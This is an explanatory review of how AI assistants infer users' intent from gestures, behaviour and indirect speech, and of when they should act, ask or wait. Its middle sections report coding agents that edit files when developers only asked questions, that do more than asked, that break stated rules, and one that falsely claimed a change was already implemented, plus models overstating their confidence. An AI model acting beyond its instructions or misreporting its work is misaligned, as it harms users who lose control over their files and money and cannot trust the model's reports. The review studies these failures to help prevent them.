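Here *c*(*s*) is the effort of making signal *s*, and α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best signal. If α is 1 and all signals take equal effort, the speaker chooses each signal in proportion to the probability that the literal listener, on receiving it, assigns to the speaker's actual wish.

The *pragmatic listener* then works back from the signal to the wish:

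*L*₁(*w* | *s*) ∝ *S*₁(*s* | *w*) × *P*(*w*)

Suppose that a single pinch over a bill can mean "pay" or "photograph", a double pinch can mean only "pay", and both wishes are equally likely beforehand. The literal listener gives "pay" a probability of 0.5 after a single pinch and 1 after a double pinch. For a speaker who wants to pay, these probabilities are the weights of the two gestures, which scale to 1/3 for the single pinch and 2/3 for the double. A speaker who wants a photograph can use only the single pinch.

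| Speaker's wish | Single pinch | Double pinch |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Photograph | 1 | 0 |

A single pinch is thus three times as likely from someone who wants a photograph as from someone who wants to pay. With equal priors, the pragmatic listener reads it as "photograph" with a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. The agreed meaning of a single pinch fits both wishes equally well, so the listener favors "photograph" only because the wearer did not make a double pinch.

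The result depends on the assumptions. If α is 2, the speaker picks the clearer signal more consistently, so the probability of "photograph" rises to 0.83. If a double pinch is awkward enough to halve its weight, people who want to pay will use it less often, so the probability falls to 0.67. Priors can also outweigh the signal. If this person pays seven bills for every one they photograph, a single pinch raises the probability of "photograph" only from 0.125 to 0.23, and "pay" remains the better guess.

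The inference works only if the alternative signals are part of the common ground, and listing them in the manual is not enough. A wearer who does not know that the double pinch exists will make a single pinch for either wish, so the true probability of "photograph" stays at 0.5. An assistant that still calculates 0.75 and photographs the bill every time will be wrong in half of cases instead of the predicted quarter. If the assistant assigns a probability *k* to the wearer knowing the double pinch, the correct probability of "photograph" is 3/(6 − 2*k*), which is 0.6 when *k* is 0.5.

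### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The model has no way to interpret an ordinary glance. Its second step describes someone choosing a signal for a listener, and a person who glances at a bill has not made such a choice. The assistant can still ask what goal would make the person's behaviour sensible. *Inverse planning* does this by assuming that people usually take efficient steps towards their goals:

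*P*(*a* | *g*) ∝ exp(−β*Q*(*a*, *g*))

*Q*(*a*, *g*) is the total cost of reaching goal *g* by starting with action *a*, and a higher β means the person more reliably takes the lowest-cost route. Multiplying the probability of the action given each goal by that goal's prior, then scaling the results to sum to 1, gives the probability of each goal given the action.

Suppose the person carries the bill to the window. If they want a photograph, going to the window takes 4 units of effort and staying at the table takes 6, because the light there is bad. If they want to pay, going to the window takes 5 and staying takes 3. With β at 1, someone who wants a photograph goes to the window with probability 0.88, and someone who wants to pay does so with probability 0.12. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "photograph" is now 0.88. This inference works even if the person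 doesn't know the assistant exists. But if they went to the window because they couldn't read the print, and the assistant did not consider reading aloud as a possible goal, it will still wrongly give "photograph" a probability of 0.88.

An assistant can also combine behaviour with messages. If the person pinches once while walking to the window, and the walk and the pinch are independent given the goal, the probability that the goal is "photograph" rises to about 0.96.

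*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that combines observed actions and spoken instructions. It assumes that the human makes a plan for both themselves and the assistant, carries out their own part, and mentions a few important steps in an instruction. For each possible goal, CLIPS calculates how well the plan fits the human's actions, and a language model estimates how likely the instruction would be under that plan. CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain possible.

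In one of the test problems, the human puts three plates on a table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The human doesn't say how many, but the plates suggest three of each. In another, the human asks for a red key but needs two to reach a gem, so CLIPS fetches both. CLIPS can also help before it has settled on which goal the human has. When a human asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it picks the one that leads to both gems the human may want.

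The assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of what the human wants. If CLIPS did so, it might infer from its own inaction that the human had a goal that needed no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoided this by updating the probabilities only on the human's actions and words.

Researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a grid of doors, keys and gems, and on 25 in a simulated household. On the grid, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for a version that used only the instruction and 0.31 for one that used only the actions. In the household, the figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. One hundred people also judged grid problems, and their average judgements about the goals had a correlation of 0.93 with those of CLIPS. GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images, gave the true goal a probability of 0.29.

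The comparison with GPT-4V is weak evidence about current models, and it was lopsided because CLIPS had an exact description of the grid while GPT-4V had a picture. The versions of CLIPS without words or without actions are a fairer comparison, and they show that each source of evidence adds a good deal to the other. It is less certain how far this carries over to a kitchen, because CLIPS considered every possible goal, and there were only four on the grid and between six and twelve in the household. The human it helped was also a program that planned roughly as CLIPS assumed, and CLIPS could not ask questions.

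Zhi-Xuan and other researchers later developed a model that doesn't need a complete list of possible goals at the start. It generates plausible goals from what a person has already achieved, then tests them by inverse planning. Members of the same group also extended the approach to statements about what another person believes.

### How well language models do this

Most assistants do not do these calculations explicitly. They pass the words and the scene to a language model, which may have learned similar inferences from text. *On the Same Wavelength?* tested this with a party game in which one player gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites. When the target was 70 on a scale from "hot" (0) to "cold" (100), the clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76.3. The clue has no fixed numerical meaning, so the listener has to consider why the speaker chose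 it.

The test used 50 pairs of opposites with two targets each. Researchers recruited 708 people to write clues and make guesses, and collected 40 guesses for the best clue to each target. The largest language models came close to human accuracy, and the best model in each family generally correlated above 0.9 with people's average guesses. Small models did worse. Telling a model to reason step by step helped, but adding the Rational Speech Acts calculation did not significantly improve its accuracy as a listener. But when the model had to produce clues, the calculation outperformed both direct answers and step-by-step reasoning.

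The models matched people's average guesses better than their disagreements, since people's guesses for the same clue varied more than the models' did. An assistant that acts whenever its probability passes a threshold needs that probability to reflect how much people's guesses vary. If it gives "pay" a probability of 0.95 when only 70% of people would guess that, it may be right about the most common guess but still act when it should have asked.

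The newest models in the test, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025. Later models probably interpret the clues at least as easily, but a more accurate model does not necessarily have a more realistic spread.

*Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys datasets that cover implicature, indirect requests, words such as "this" and "that", and the influence of social norms. Many of these datasets use multiple-choice questions, which make the task easier because the model only has to pick the right interpretation from a list. An assistant that receives a pinch gesture over a bill has to come up with the possible interpretations itself. The datasets are also mainly about language, so a high score shows that a model can interpret indirect sentences but not that it can interpret a gesture made without words.

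### Whether theories of human conversation fit machines

Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that researchers rely too heavily on Grice when they test language models. Grice's theory describes rational, cooperative people who care whether what they say is true, whereas language models are trained to predict probable text. Gvoždiak cites experiments by Thomas McCoy and colleagues in which models did better when a task was common in their training data and when the correct answer was likely text, even when the difficulty was the same. A model may therefore fail a test of implicature because the wording is unusual. Gvoždiak prefers the Rational Speech Acts model because it works with degrees of probability and with how useful an utterance is, which seems closer to how language models operate.

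The philosopher Reto Gubelmann offers a reason to keep human standards. Gvoždiak reports Gubelmann's view that words get their meaning from the norms of the community that uses them, and that those norms leave traces in the text models learn from. A model could then learn to interpret an implicature correctly without having a speaker's motives. The results of the guessing game fit this view, since the large models came close to human accuracy with no added theory of the speaker. The results do not rule out Gvoždiak's own view, because a model could reach the same averages in a different way and go wrong on unfamiliar cases.

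Switching to the Rational Speech Acts model also keeps the human assumptions, since its speaker is still cooperative and roughly rational, as Gvoždiak acknowledges. These assumptions are less of a problem than they may seem for an assistant on a pair of glasses, because the pinch it interprets is made by a person. How people choose signals for a machine matters more. Gvoždiak cites research by Andrea Guzman and Seth Lewis on users who respond to a machine's human-like features, such as its voice, even though they know it is a machine. A wearer who hears a friendly voice and expects a friend's understanding may signal too little. If the wearer expects a crude device instead, they may spell out what the assistant could have inferred, and the assistant may then look for a special reason for the extra detail.

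Whether an assistant can share common ground with its wearer depends partly on what common ground is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* describes three views of it, as a set of propositions, a structure of mental states or a structure of norms. The first view allows for sharing, since a program can keep a list of propositions. Under the second, an assistant without beliefs would have no common ground with anyone, though it could still predict what the wearer takes for granted.

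Gvoždiak also describes "context frustration", a paradox in which a system receives more context but understands it less, and users have to establish the missing conditions for communication themselves. Danry and colleagues' experiment is a partial counterexample, because the gaze data meant readers had to explain somewhat less, even though it sometimes misled the system.

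## How and why assistants misread intent

When an assistant infers most of an instruction from context, many of its mistakes will come from context too. Suppose the assistant in the kitchen has no information about this wearer's habits, so it starts from what people generally want done with a paper bill. Its priors are 0.60 for paying, 0.20 for photographing, 0.15 for setting a reminder and 0.05 for reading aloud. This wearer wants a photograph and makes a gesture that is twice as likely from someone who wants a photograph as from someone who wants any of the other three actions.

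By Bayes' rule, the gesture doubles the weight of photographing relative to the others, so the four weights become 0.60, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. Dividing by their total of 1.20 gives paying a probability of 0.50 and photographing 0.33. The assistant therefore still favours paying, even though the gesture was evidence for photographing, the right answer. If the wearer had instead spoken words that were 50 times as likely if they wanted a photograph than if they wanted anything else, the same priors would have given photographing a probability of 0.93.

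| Wish | Prior | After the gesture (2 to 1) | After spoken words instead (50 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.60 | 1/2 | 0.06 |
| Photograph | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.93 |
| Reminder | 0.15 | 1/8 | 0.01 |
| Read aloud | 0.05 | 1/24 | 0.005 |

With these priors, a signal must favour a photograph over paying by more than 3 to 1 to make the photograph the more likely intent. For reading aloud, the ratio must exceed 12 to 1. Clear speech easily exceeds both thresholds, so the remaining errors come mostly from the signal itself, such as a misheard word. A weak gesture exceeds neither, so an assistant that always acts on the most likely intent will pay the bill every time it sees this gesture, even when the user wanted something else.

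Such an assistant gives paying a probability of 1/2, which is correct on average across all users. But one wearer might have a landlord who settles the bills, and might photograph 80% of them, pay 10% and split the rest between reminders and reading aloud. When this wearer makes the gesture, they want to pay only about 6% of the time, so the assistant is wrong about 94% of the time, always because it guesses that they want to pay. Making the gesture again may not help much. Two independent signals, each favoring photographing by 2 to 1, would make photographing more likely than paying, at 0.50 against 0.375, but a second pinch by the same person for the same reason adds little new evidence.

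The example assumes that the wearer was addressing the assistant, that the assistant has found the right object, and that only the choice of action is uncertain. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. The assistant can also get the extent or details of the action wrong, or rely on outdated information.

### Acting when nobody gave an instruction

Smart speakers have the longest record of this error. They listen for a wake word such as "Alexa" and start sending audio to the company's servers when they detect it, so a similar sound can set them off. This is the Midas touch problem with speech in place of gaze. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) twice played 134 hours of television from 12 shows near popular speakers in the United States and Britain. In the worst cases, a speaker activated by mistake 0.95 times an hour, or 1.43 times for every 10,000 words.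 The average was about once every five hours, according to the TV station WRAL.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, put 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber and attached light sensors to their indicator lamps. Over 13 days' worth of English-language audio, they confirmed 99 accidental triggers for "Alexa", 8 for "Hey Siri" and 197 for Microsoft's Cortana. "A lesson" triggered Alexa and "a city" triggered Siri. The companies had added a second check on their servers, but for several wake words about half of the triggers also passed that check. The researchers also took apart an Amazon Echo, which accepted a wake word if its score exceeded 0.57, or 0.43 while playing music or during a call. The lower threshold presumably helped it detect real commands over the noise but also let through more false ones.

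In 2018, an Echo in an American home recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of their contacts, who sent them the file. According to Amazon, as quoted by KPBS (2018), the Echo mistook a word in the background for "Alexa" and then mistook part of the conversation for a request to send a message. It asked aloud "To whom?" and matched more of the talk to a name in the contact list. It then asked the couple to confirm the name and interpreted further talk as "right".

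The four errors were linked, so this string of events was less unlikely than Amazon suggested. Once the speaker had been activated by mistake, everything it heard was conversation meant for someone else. At each step it searched for a request or name in words that contained neither. The confirmation question failed for the same reason, because the speaker took its answer from the same background conversation.

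A gesture assistant faces a similar problem. Suppose someone wearing a gesture-sensing wristband makes 10 deliberate pinches a day and touches finger to thumb 1,000 times for other reasons. If the wristband detects 95% of the deliberate pinches and mistakes 1% of the other contacts for pinches, it will report an average of 9.5 real pinches and 10 false ones a day. More than half of the pinches it reports would be unintended, even though it misjudges only about 1% of all the movements.

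Smart glasses have responded to a command their wearers did not give. At Meta's Connect event in 2025, a cook on stage said "Hey Meta, start Live AI" over the venue's loudspeakers. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, later said the command had started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building, UploadVR reported.

The smart-speaker errors also led to lawsuits. In October 2025 a judge gave final approval to a $95 million settlement with Apple over claims that Siri had listened to people who never said "Hey Siri", according to Lowey's *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, a notice from one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Google's similar $68 million settlement won final approval a year later. About 1.49 million claimants will receive between $2 and $56 each (Rijo, 2026, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final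 court approval*). Neither settlement establishes that the claims were true. In March 2026 a judge dismissed much of the case against Amazon after finding that the company had disclosed that accidental activations were possible, Top Class Actions (2026) reported. But some federal and state wiretap claims over these "false wakes" can go ahead, according to Courthouse News.

### Choosing the wrong object

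Even when the wearer means to instruct the assistant, it may act on the wrong thing. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* with first-person images of a hand pointing at something, each paired with a question that refers to it, sometimes only as "this". They generated most of the images in simulated rooms, and eight volunteers wearing smart glasses collected the others in shops, homes and streets. People answered 95.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 59.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant. Guessing would have scored about 30%.

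The models often chose whatever was close to the hand or stood out in the picture instead of following the line of the finger. This resembles the assistant's habit of paying every bill. People often do point at near or striking things, so a model can answer many questions well without using the finger's direction, but it fails when someone points past the mug to the bill behind it. Newer models may do better, and training helps. After Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on simulated pointing, its score rose from 58% to 78%.

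Assistants that follow a user's gaze can also pick the wrong object, or pick the right one but misjudge where it ends. *Gazeify Then Voiceify* (2026) describes a system for glasses without a display. The wearer looks at an object, and software outlines it in the camera image and describes it aloud. The outline was accurate in 53% of 828 trials, many of which used small, crowded or similar objects to make the task hard. The system outlined the background 136 times and a different object 107 times. In another 149 trials, it found the right object but outlined only part of it or included its neighbours.

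It is hard for wearers to tell from a spoken description when the system has outlined too much or too little of an object. The system sometimes outlined only the logo on a snack bag but described it as "a snack bag". A wearer who hears "an electricity bill" will accept it, even if the assistant has outlined one charge on the bill and is about to pay only that charge. When participants tried to correct the system by voice, they got the right outline in 58% of trials.

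### Treating a question as an order

Coding agents provide much better evidence about misread purposes, because developers instruct them in ordinary language and logs record what the agents do next. However, these instructions are written and give far more information than a glance.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real sessions between developers and the coding agent Claude Code and cut each one short. An auditor model then continued each session, writing the developer's messages and the results of the agent's commands, while the model under test wrote the agent's replies. In one scenario the developer asked only questions, such as how to deploy the program or why a piece of code was slow, so the agent had no reason to do more than read files and explain.

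A judge model checked whether the tested model had edited, created or deleted any files while answering. Kimi K3 did so in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. No model showed any sign of suspecting a test in these sessions. In one session, the developer asked how feasible a change would be, and DeepSeek replied that the change was fully feasible and already implemented. In another, the developer asked why Kimi had let a program fall back silently instead of stopping with an error, and whether this would create a duplicate task. Kimi agreed with both criticisms and edited three files, adding a change the developer had never mentioned.

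Kimi's written reasoning in a third session shows how this can happen. The developer had asked whether there was a better way to keep software builds separate. Kimi wrote, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", worked through possible designs at length and then edited the file. Treating the question as a request had some basis, since people do make requests in the form of questions, as Searle pointed out. But the edit was useful only if the developer wanted a change, whereas an explanation would have been useful either way.

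How often this happens depends on what counts as an edit. A human annotator reviewed ten of these sessions without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three, the model had changed only comments, Markdown text or a context document, which the annotator did not count as edits. The judge's instructions covered every file, and Lim and Neo attribute the disagreement to the annotator misreading the rule.

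By their weighted estimate, the annotator would have upheld about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts. If that share held for every model, Kimi's 31 sessions would fall to about 17, though ten reviewed cases are too few to rely on. The strict rule is the better test of whether a model takes a question as permission to act, because rewriting a comment is still acting. But it is a poor measure of harm, because changing a comment doesn't change what the program does.

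The scenario also has limits as evidence. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is related to one of the tested models, was both the auditor and the judge. The sessions began with work by Claude, which was not among the tested models, so each tested model had to continue from a history that another model had written.

### Doing too much, or getting the details wrong

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied what developers objected to when using coding agents. They collected 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained. A second pass removed episodes that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of these to be genuine.

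The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 27% of the episodes, and in 44% of those the developer had left an important detail out of the instruction. The agent typically filled the gap with something plausible. One agent was asked for pagination, which lets a user move through numbered pages, but built a list that kept loading as the user scrolled. The 44% is approximate because the language model's labels for causes matched the labels the human reviewers agreed on only 72% of the time.

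In 10% of the episodes, the agent did more than the developer had asked. Some agents treated a discussion question or a request for an explanation as permission to change the code, so the error that Lim and Neo set up also occurs without an auditor. Others treated a narrow task as permission to add infrastructure or rework the design. About 39% of these episodes also involved a misread intention. This overlap makes sense because an agent that has guessed a larger purpose behind a small request will treat the extra work as part of the task. At the kitchen table, an assistant might pay the bill correctly and then set up automatic payments for all future bills.

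An action can have the right purpose and scope but still have one wrong argument. Some of the agents Tang and colleagues studied published the wrong page to a live website or saved work to the wrong branch of a project. In the 2018 Echo case, nobody had named a recipient, so the device invented one. Yang and colleagues also list missing arguments among the failures of their smart-glasses agent. When the wearer supplies no details, the assistant has to fill in every argument itself, and a payment to last month's electricity supplier looks as complete as one to the right company.

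In the largest group of episodes, 38%, the agent broke a rule that the developer had stated. Inferring intent more carefully would not fix most of these failures, because the agent had already been told what the developer wanted. A more detailed instruction leaves the assistant less to guess but does not ensure that the assistant follows it.

In 90.5% of the episodes, the errors only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. But the developers themselves did much to limit the harm. Among the episodes that visibly ended in a fix, the agent corrected itself after the developer objected in 91% of cases and without prompting in 3%.

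These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often an agent goes wrong, and they exclude developers who undid a change without complaining. They can't be used as error rates for glasses either, but the errors probably arise in the same way. Even developers who type whole sentences leave out details that agents fill in with plausible actions, and a pinch over a bill leaves out almost everything. Developers can also read and undo what the agent changed, while someone wearing glasses without a display may first learn of a wrong payment from their bank.

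### Relying on outdated context

An assistant may interpret a signal correctly but apply it to a situation that has changed. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.3% of their episodes to lost context. One agent went back to a visual style the developer had replaced, and another deleted something the developer had asked it to keep. In the Connect demonstration, the cook asked what to do first to make a sauce, and the glasses kept answering that he had already combined the base ingredients. Bosworth's explanation that too many glasses had overloaded the server does not account for that answer.

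Stored preferences can also go out of date and still influence answers. In one case from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how memory distorts a model's answers, a user who had once been interested in texts and rhythms from the Pacific Islands asked for resources on Indian classical music theory. The agent recognised the new preference and recommended suitable Indian resources, but still tied them to the old interest.

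A remnant like that does little harm in a reading list, but it could matter more in a payment, where an old account number is wrong. A brief signal is also less likely to correct the mistake, because a person can mention the new account in a typed request but not with a pinch.

### Whose wishes assistants misread

If errors follow the priors, they should repeatedly affect the same people. Tang and colleagues' data loosely fit this prediction. A session had a 52% chance of containing a misalignment if the previous session in the same project had one, and a 34% chance if it did not. Each type of error also tended to recur. But a hard project or a developer who complains readily would produce the same pattern, and the study did not measure how unusual each developer's wishes were.

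Schönherr and colleagues found no notable difference between male and female voices in the number of times they accidentally triggered voice assistants. Language did matter, at least for some wake words. A smart speaker can mistake the German "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), which is common in weather forecasts, for "Amazon", and a Chinese word for "big brother" for "Echo". In Dubois and colleagues' experiments, speech in languages other than English also woke the devices, so WRAL suggested that households where English is a second language may face more mistaken recordings. These results concern whether a device wakes, and are little evidence of whether it understands what someone wants.

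Remembering an individual's habits can correct a bad prior, but it can also cause errors when those habits change. If the assistant learned that the wearer with the helpful landlord photographs 80% of bills and pays 10%, it would put the probability of photographing at 0.89 after the same weak gesture, and it would almost always be right. If the wearer then moves house and has to pay the bills, the stored habit will still favour a photograph by 8 to 1, so the assistant will take one even when a gesture favours paying, unless it does so by at least that much. If the assistant also counts each photograph it takes as further evidence of the habit, each mistake will make the next more likely.

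Current models often apply stored preferences that have nothing to do with a request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tested whether models can tell when a preference is irrelevant. When it was, people ignored it 86% of the time in the simpler version of the test, and models ignored it between 6% and 38% of the time. In one example, a user asked for a gift for a cat, and the user's stored taste for lively reunions pushed the answer towards a party.

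Models also fail to use relevant memories. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes an agent that learned of a user's peanut allergy while polishing an email, then recommended pad thai with crushed peanuts in a later session. Even the best systems in that study acted appropriately on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they remembered. Storing more information about someone with unusual wishes is therefore not enough to protect them, because the assistant may ignore the one fact that sets them apart and apply others that are irrelevant.

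Some researchers are trying to make assistants' memory more selective. *HabitusMem* (2026) proposes a memory store that tracks how credible each preference is, where it applies, and whether the user has changed or withdrawn it. *MemSyco-Bench* recommends marking old memories as active, replaced, contradicted or of historical interest only, because favouring the newest entry is not enough. For the wearer who moved house, the assistant would keep the photographs on record as a habit from the old address, but would no longer treat them as a reason not to pay.

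## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

Suppose the assistant at the kitchen table estimates a 0.7 probability that the wearer wants to pay the bill. Whether it should pay depends on how much harm a wrong payment would do and how much trouble a question would cause. Deleting an unwanted photograph takes a moment, but recovering money from the wrong company may take weeks, so the assistant needs to be much surer before paying than before taking a photograph.

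### The action threshold

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied decision theory to this choice. Horvitz gave a value to each combination of what the software does and what the user wants, and the software then picks the option with the highest expected value. The formulas below are a special case of that method.

Let *p* be the probability of the candidate that the assistant is considering, *G* the gain from doing what the person wants, *L* the loss from doing something else, and *c* the cost of asking. Doing nothing has a value of zero. Assume for now that the person does want something and always answers correctly, so that the assistant does the right thing after it asks. The expected values are then:

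- acting: *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- asking: *G* − *c*

Acting is better than asking when *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *G* − *c*, which rearranges to:

*p* > 1 − *c*/(*G* + *L*)

This is the *action threshold*. If the assistant can't ask, or if a question costs more than *G*, it has to compare acting with doing nothing instead. Doing nothing is better than acting when:

*p* < *L*/(*G* + *L*)

For the bill, let the benefit of the right action, *G*, be 1, and let asking a question reduce that benefit by *c* = 0.5. Let the loss, *L*, be 9 for a wrong payment and 0.2 for a wrong photograph.

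| Action | Loss if wrong | Act rather than ask above | Act rather than do nothing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 9 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Photograph | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

At a probability of 0.7, paying has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, compared with 0.5 for asking. Taking the photograph at the same probability has an expected value of 0.64. A confidence of 70% is therefore high enough to take the photograph but far too low to make the payment.

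The most probable candidate is not always the best one to act on. After the weak gesture in the earlier example, paying had a probability of 1/2 and photographing 1/3. Paying is then worth −4 and photographing 0.2, so the assistant should ask. If the penalty for asking were 0.9, asking would be worth only 0.1, and taking a photograph would be the best choice even though the wearer more probably wants to pay.

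Asking is also a waste when one action would satisfy every wish the wearer might still have. If the wearer might want either a photograph of the bill for the files or a reminder with the photograph attached, the assistant can take the photograph straight away. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested language models on pairs of cases that differed in whether such an action existed. The models could identify when they needed to ask, but they also asked or proposed changes when an action was already justified.

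Horvitz's system, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It did nothing below one threshold, asked between that threshold and a higher one, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment above the higher one. The lower threshold exists because a question brings no benefit if the user wants nothing. Asking is therefore worth *pG* − *c*, which is better than doing nothing only if *p* exceeds *c*/*G*. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. Photographing the bill when payment is uncertain similarly substitutes a smaller action.

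The losses of 9 and 0.2 are invented, and a real assistant would need a source for such figures. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) estimates the consequences by simulation. At each decision it copies the state of the agent's environment, tries each available option for one turn, and lets the same model continue from there. It then compares how often each option leads to success, how much interaction it takes and whether it causes a critical error. This works only if the developers can copy the environment, so it can't be used to test a payment at a real bank.

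### Build What I Mean

The benchmark Build What I Mean tests this decision with fixed payoffs, so the correct threshold is easy to calculate. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had language models follow written instructions to build structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions left out a colour or a number. If a speaker asks for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" beside them, a listener would naturally infer that the second stack is blue too.

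One speaker, "Pragmatic Pia", left out a detail only when the natural inference would supply it correctly. The other, "Literal Lisa", also left out details that the inference would get wrong. Each gave 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete. The natural inference was right for only 4 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions.

In the first experiment, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could not ask questions. After building each structure, they rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and were then told what the speaker had meant. When instructions were complete, they were right more than 95% of the time, and their confidence did not depend on the speaker. When instructions were incomplete, average confidence was lower for Lisa than for Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT, 0.28 for Gemini and only 0.1 for Claude. Claude still rated its confidence at about 3.2 for Lisa's incomplete instructions, although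 the natural inference was wrong for two-thirds of them.

The second experiment replaced the ratings with points. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. The model could give up 5 points to ask one question per instruction, and the answer was always correct. With *G* = 10, *L* = 10 and *c* = 5, the action threshold is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. Inferring what Pia left out is always right, which is well above the threshold, while inferring what Lisa left out is right only one time in three. A builder that has learned this should never question Pia and should ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction.

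| Model | Questions to Pia (of 12 incomplete instructions) | Questions to Lisa (of 12) | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

No model came close to this strategy. GPT asked almost nothing, and the other two asked Pia nearly as often as Lisa. Accuracy alone does not show how this affected their scores. Applying the payoffs to the figures in the table gives about 184 points for GPT, 166 for Gemini and 225 for Claude, so Gemini scored lower than GPT despite building more structures correctly. A builder that asked only Lisa and made no other mistakes would score 340. Gemini also built about one structure in seven wrong despite asking about nearly every omission, which suggests that some of its errors were unrelated to the missing details.

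GPT and Gemini had thus detected in the first experiment that Lisa was less reliable, but they did not adjust their questions in the second. This may be partly because they misidentified what made Lisa harder to follow. When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, their answers were that Lisa left out more information, although both speakers left out the same amount. Treating omissions themselves as the problem could explain why Gemini asked about every one, but not why GPT kept guessing while losing 10 points at a time on Lisa's instructions. The models gave no ratings in the second experiment, so it is also unclear whether GPT was uncertain when it guessed.

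The penalty for asking a question did affect how often the models asked. In a pilot with no penalty (*c* = 0), they asked about almost every incomplete instruction, which is the right policy because the action threshold is then 1.

People did adjust to the speaker. In an earlier study with the same instructions, the 40 participants who asked at least one question asked one on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia. The comparison with the models is rough, though. These participants were half of the sample, lost no points for asking, and never received an answer. Each model had only four sessions, and all three date from 2025.

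### Where the probability comes from

An action threshold is only as reliable as the probability the assistant compares with it. The simplest way to get this probability is to ask the model. In Matsnev (2026), *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, GPT-5.1 stated its confidence while it shopped on a simulated website, did chores in a text-based household and used copies of real websites. Its confidence exceeded its success rate in every setting, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. Matsnev suggests that agents tend to justify an action they have already chosen rather than criticise it.

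Overconfidence of this kind matters much more for the payment than for the photograph. An assistant that states a confidence of 0.96 but is right only 72% of the time will pay, with an expected value of −1.8 per payment. Taking the photograph would still be worth 0.66, which is better than asking. Matsnev found stated confidence more useful for ranking tasks, since those with higher figures tended to succeed more often. Developers can correct the figures by checking how often an assistant that says 0.9 is right, but this takes a lot of data at the high accuracy that payments require. An assistant that is right only 95% of the time still has about a 5% chance of making 59 correct payments in a row, so a household's own history would take a long time to show that its assistant does better than that.

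A second source is the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next word or part of a word. Companies often don't give developers these probabilities. The probabilities also depend on wording, so "pay it" and "settle the bill" would split the probability of a single wish between them. Bila and colleagues cite evidence that these probabilities poorly predict when people would ask for clarification, unless the model has to choose from a short list of options.

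Developers can also run the model several times and count how often its answers agree. If 14 of 20 runs choose to pay, the estimate for paying is 0.7. This multiplies the time and cost of every step, and agreement shows only that the model is consistent. A model that has learned that people usually pay bills may choose payment in all 20 runs for a wearer who wants a photograph. Models showed a similar weakness in the hidden-number guessing game described earlier, where their guesses varied less than people's.

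*Conformal prediction* is a way to use unreliable probabilities safely. In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues presented KnowNo, which used it to decide when a robot should ask for help. Suppose developers have 99 past situations where they know what the person wanted, and want the assistant's shortlist to contain the right wish 90% of the time. They note the probability the model gave to the right wish in each situation and find the cut-off that 90 of the 99 reach. If the cut-off is 0.2, the assistant keeps every candidate at or above it. After the weak gesture over the bill, it would keep paying (1/2) and photographing (1/3) and drop the rest. Because two candidates remain, it would ask. If only one remained, it would act.

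The shortlist contains the right wish at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. But this holds only if new situations resemble past ones. The 90% is also an average across everyone, so the shortlist could omit the right wish most of the time for the wearer whose landlord pays the bills. And the rate is the same however serious a mistake would be, although 90% would be more than enough for taking a photograph and too low for making a payment.

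### Unclear requests and difficult tasks

A single confidence figure mixes two kinds of doubt. An assistant may be unsure whether the wearer wants to pay the electricity bill, or whether it has found the right page on the company's website. Asking the wearer resolves the first doubt but probably not the second.

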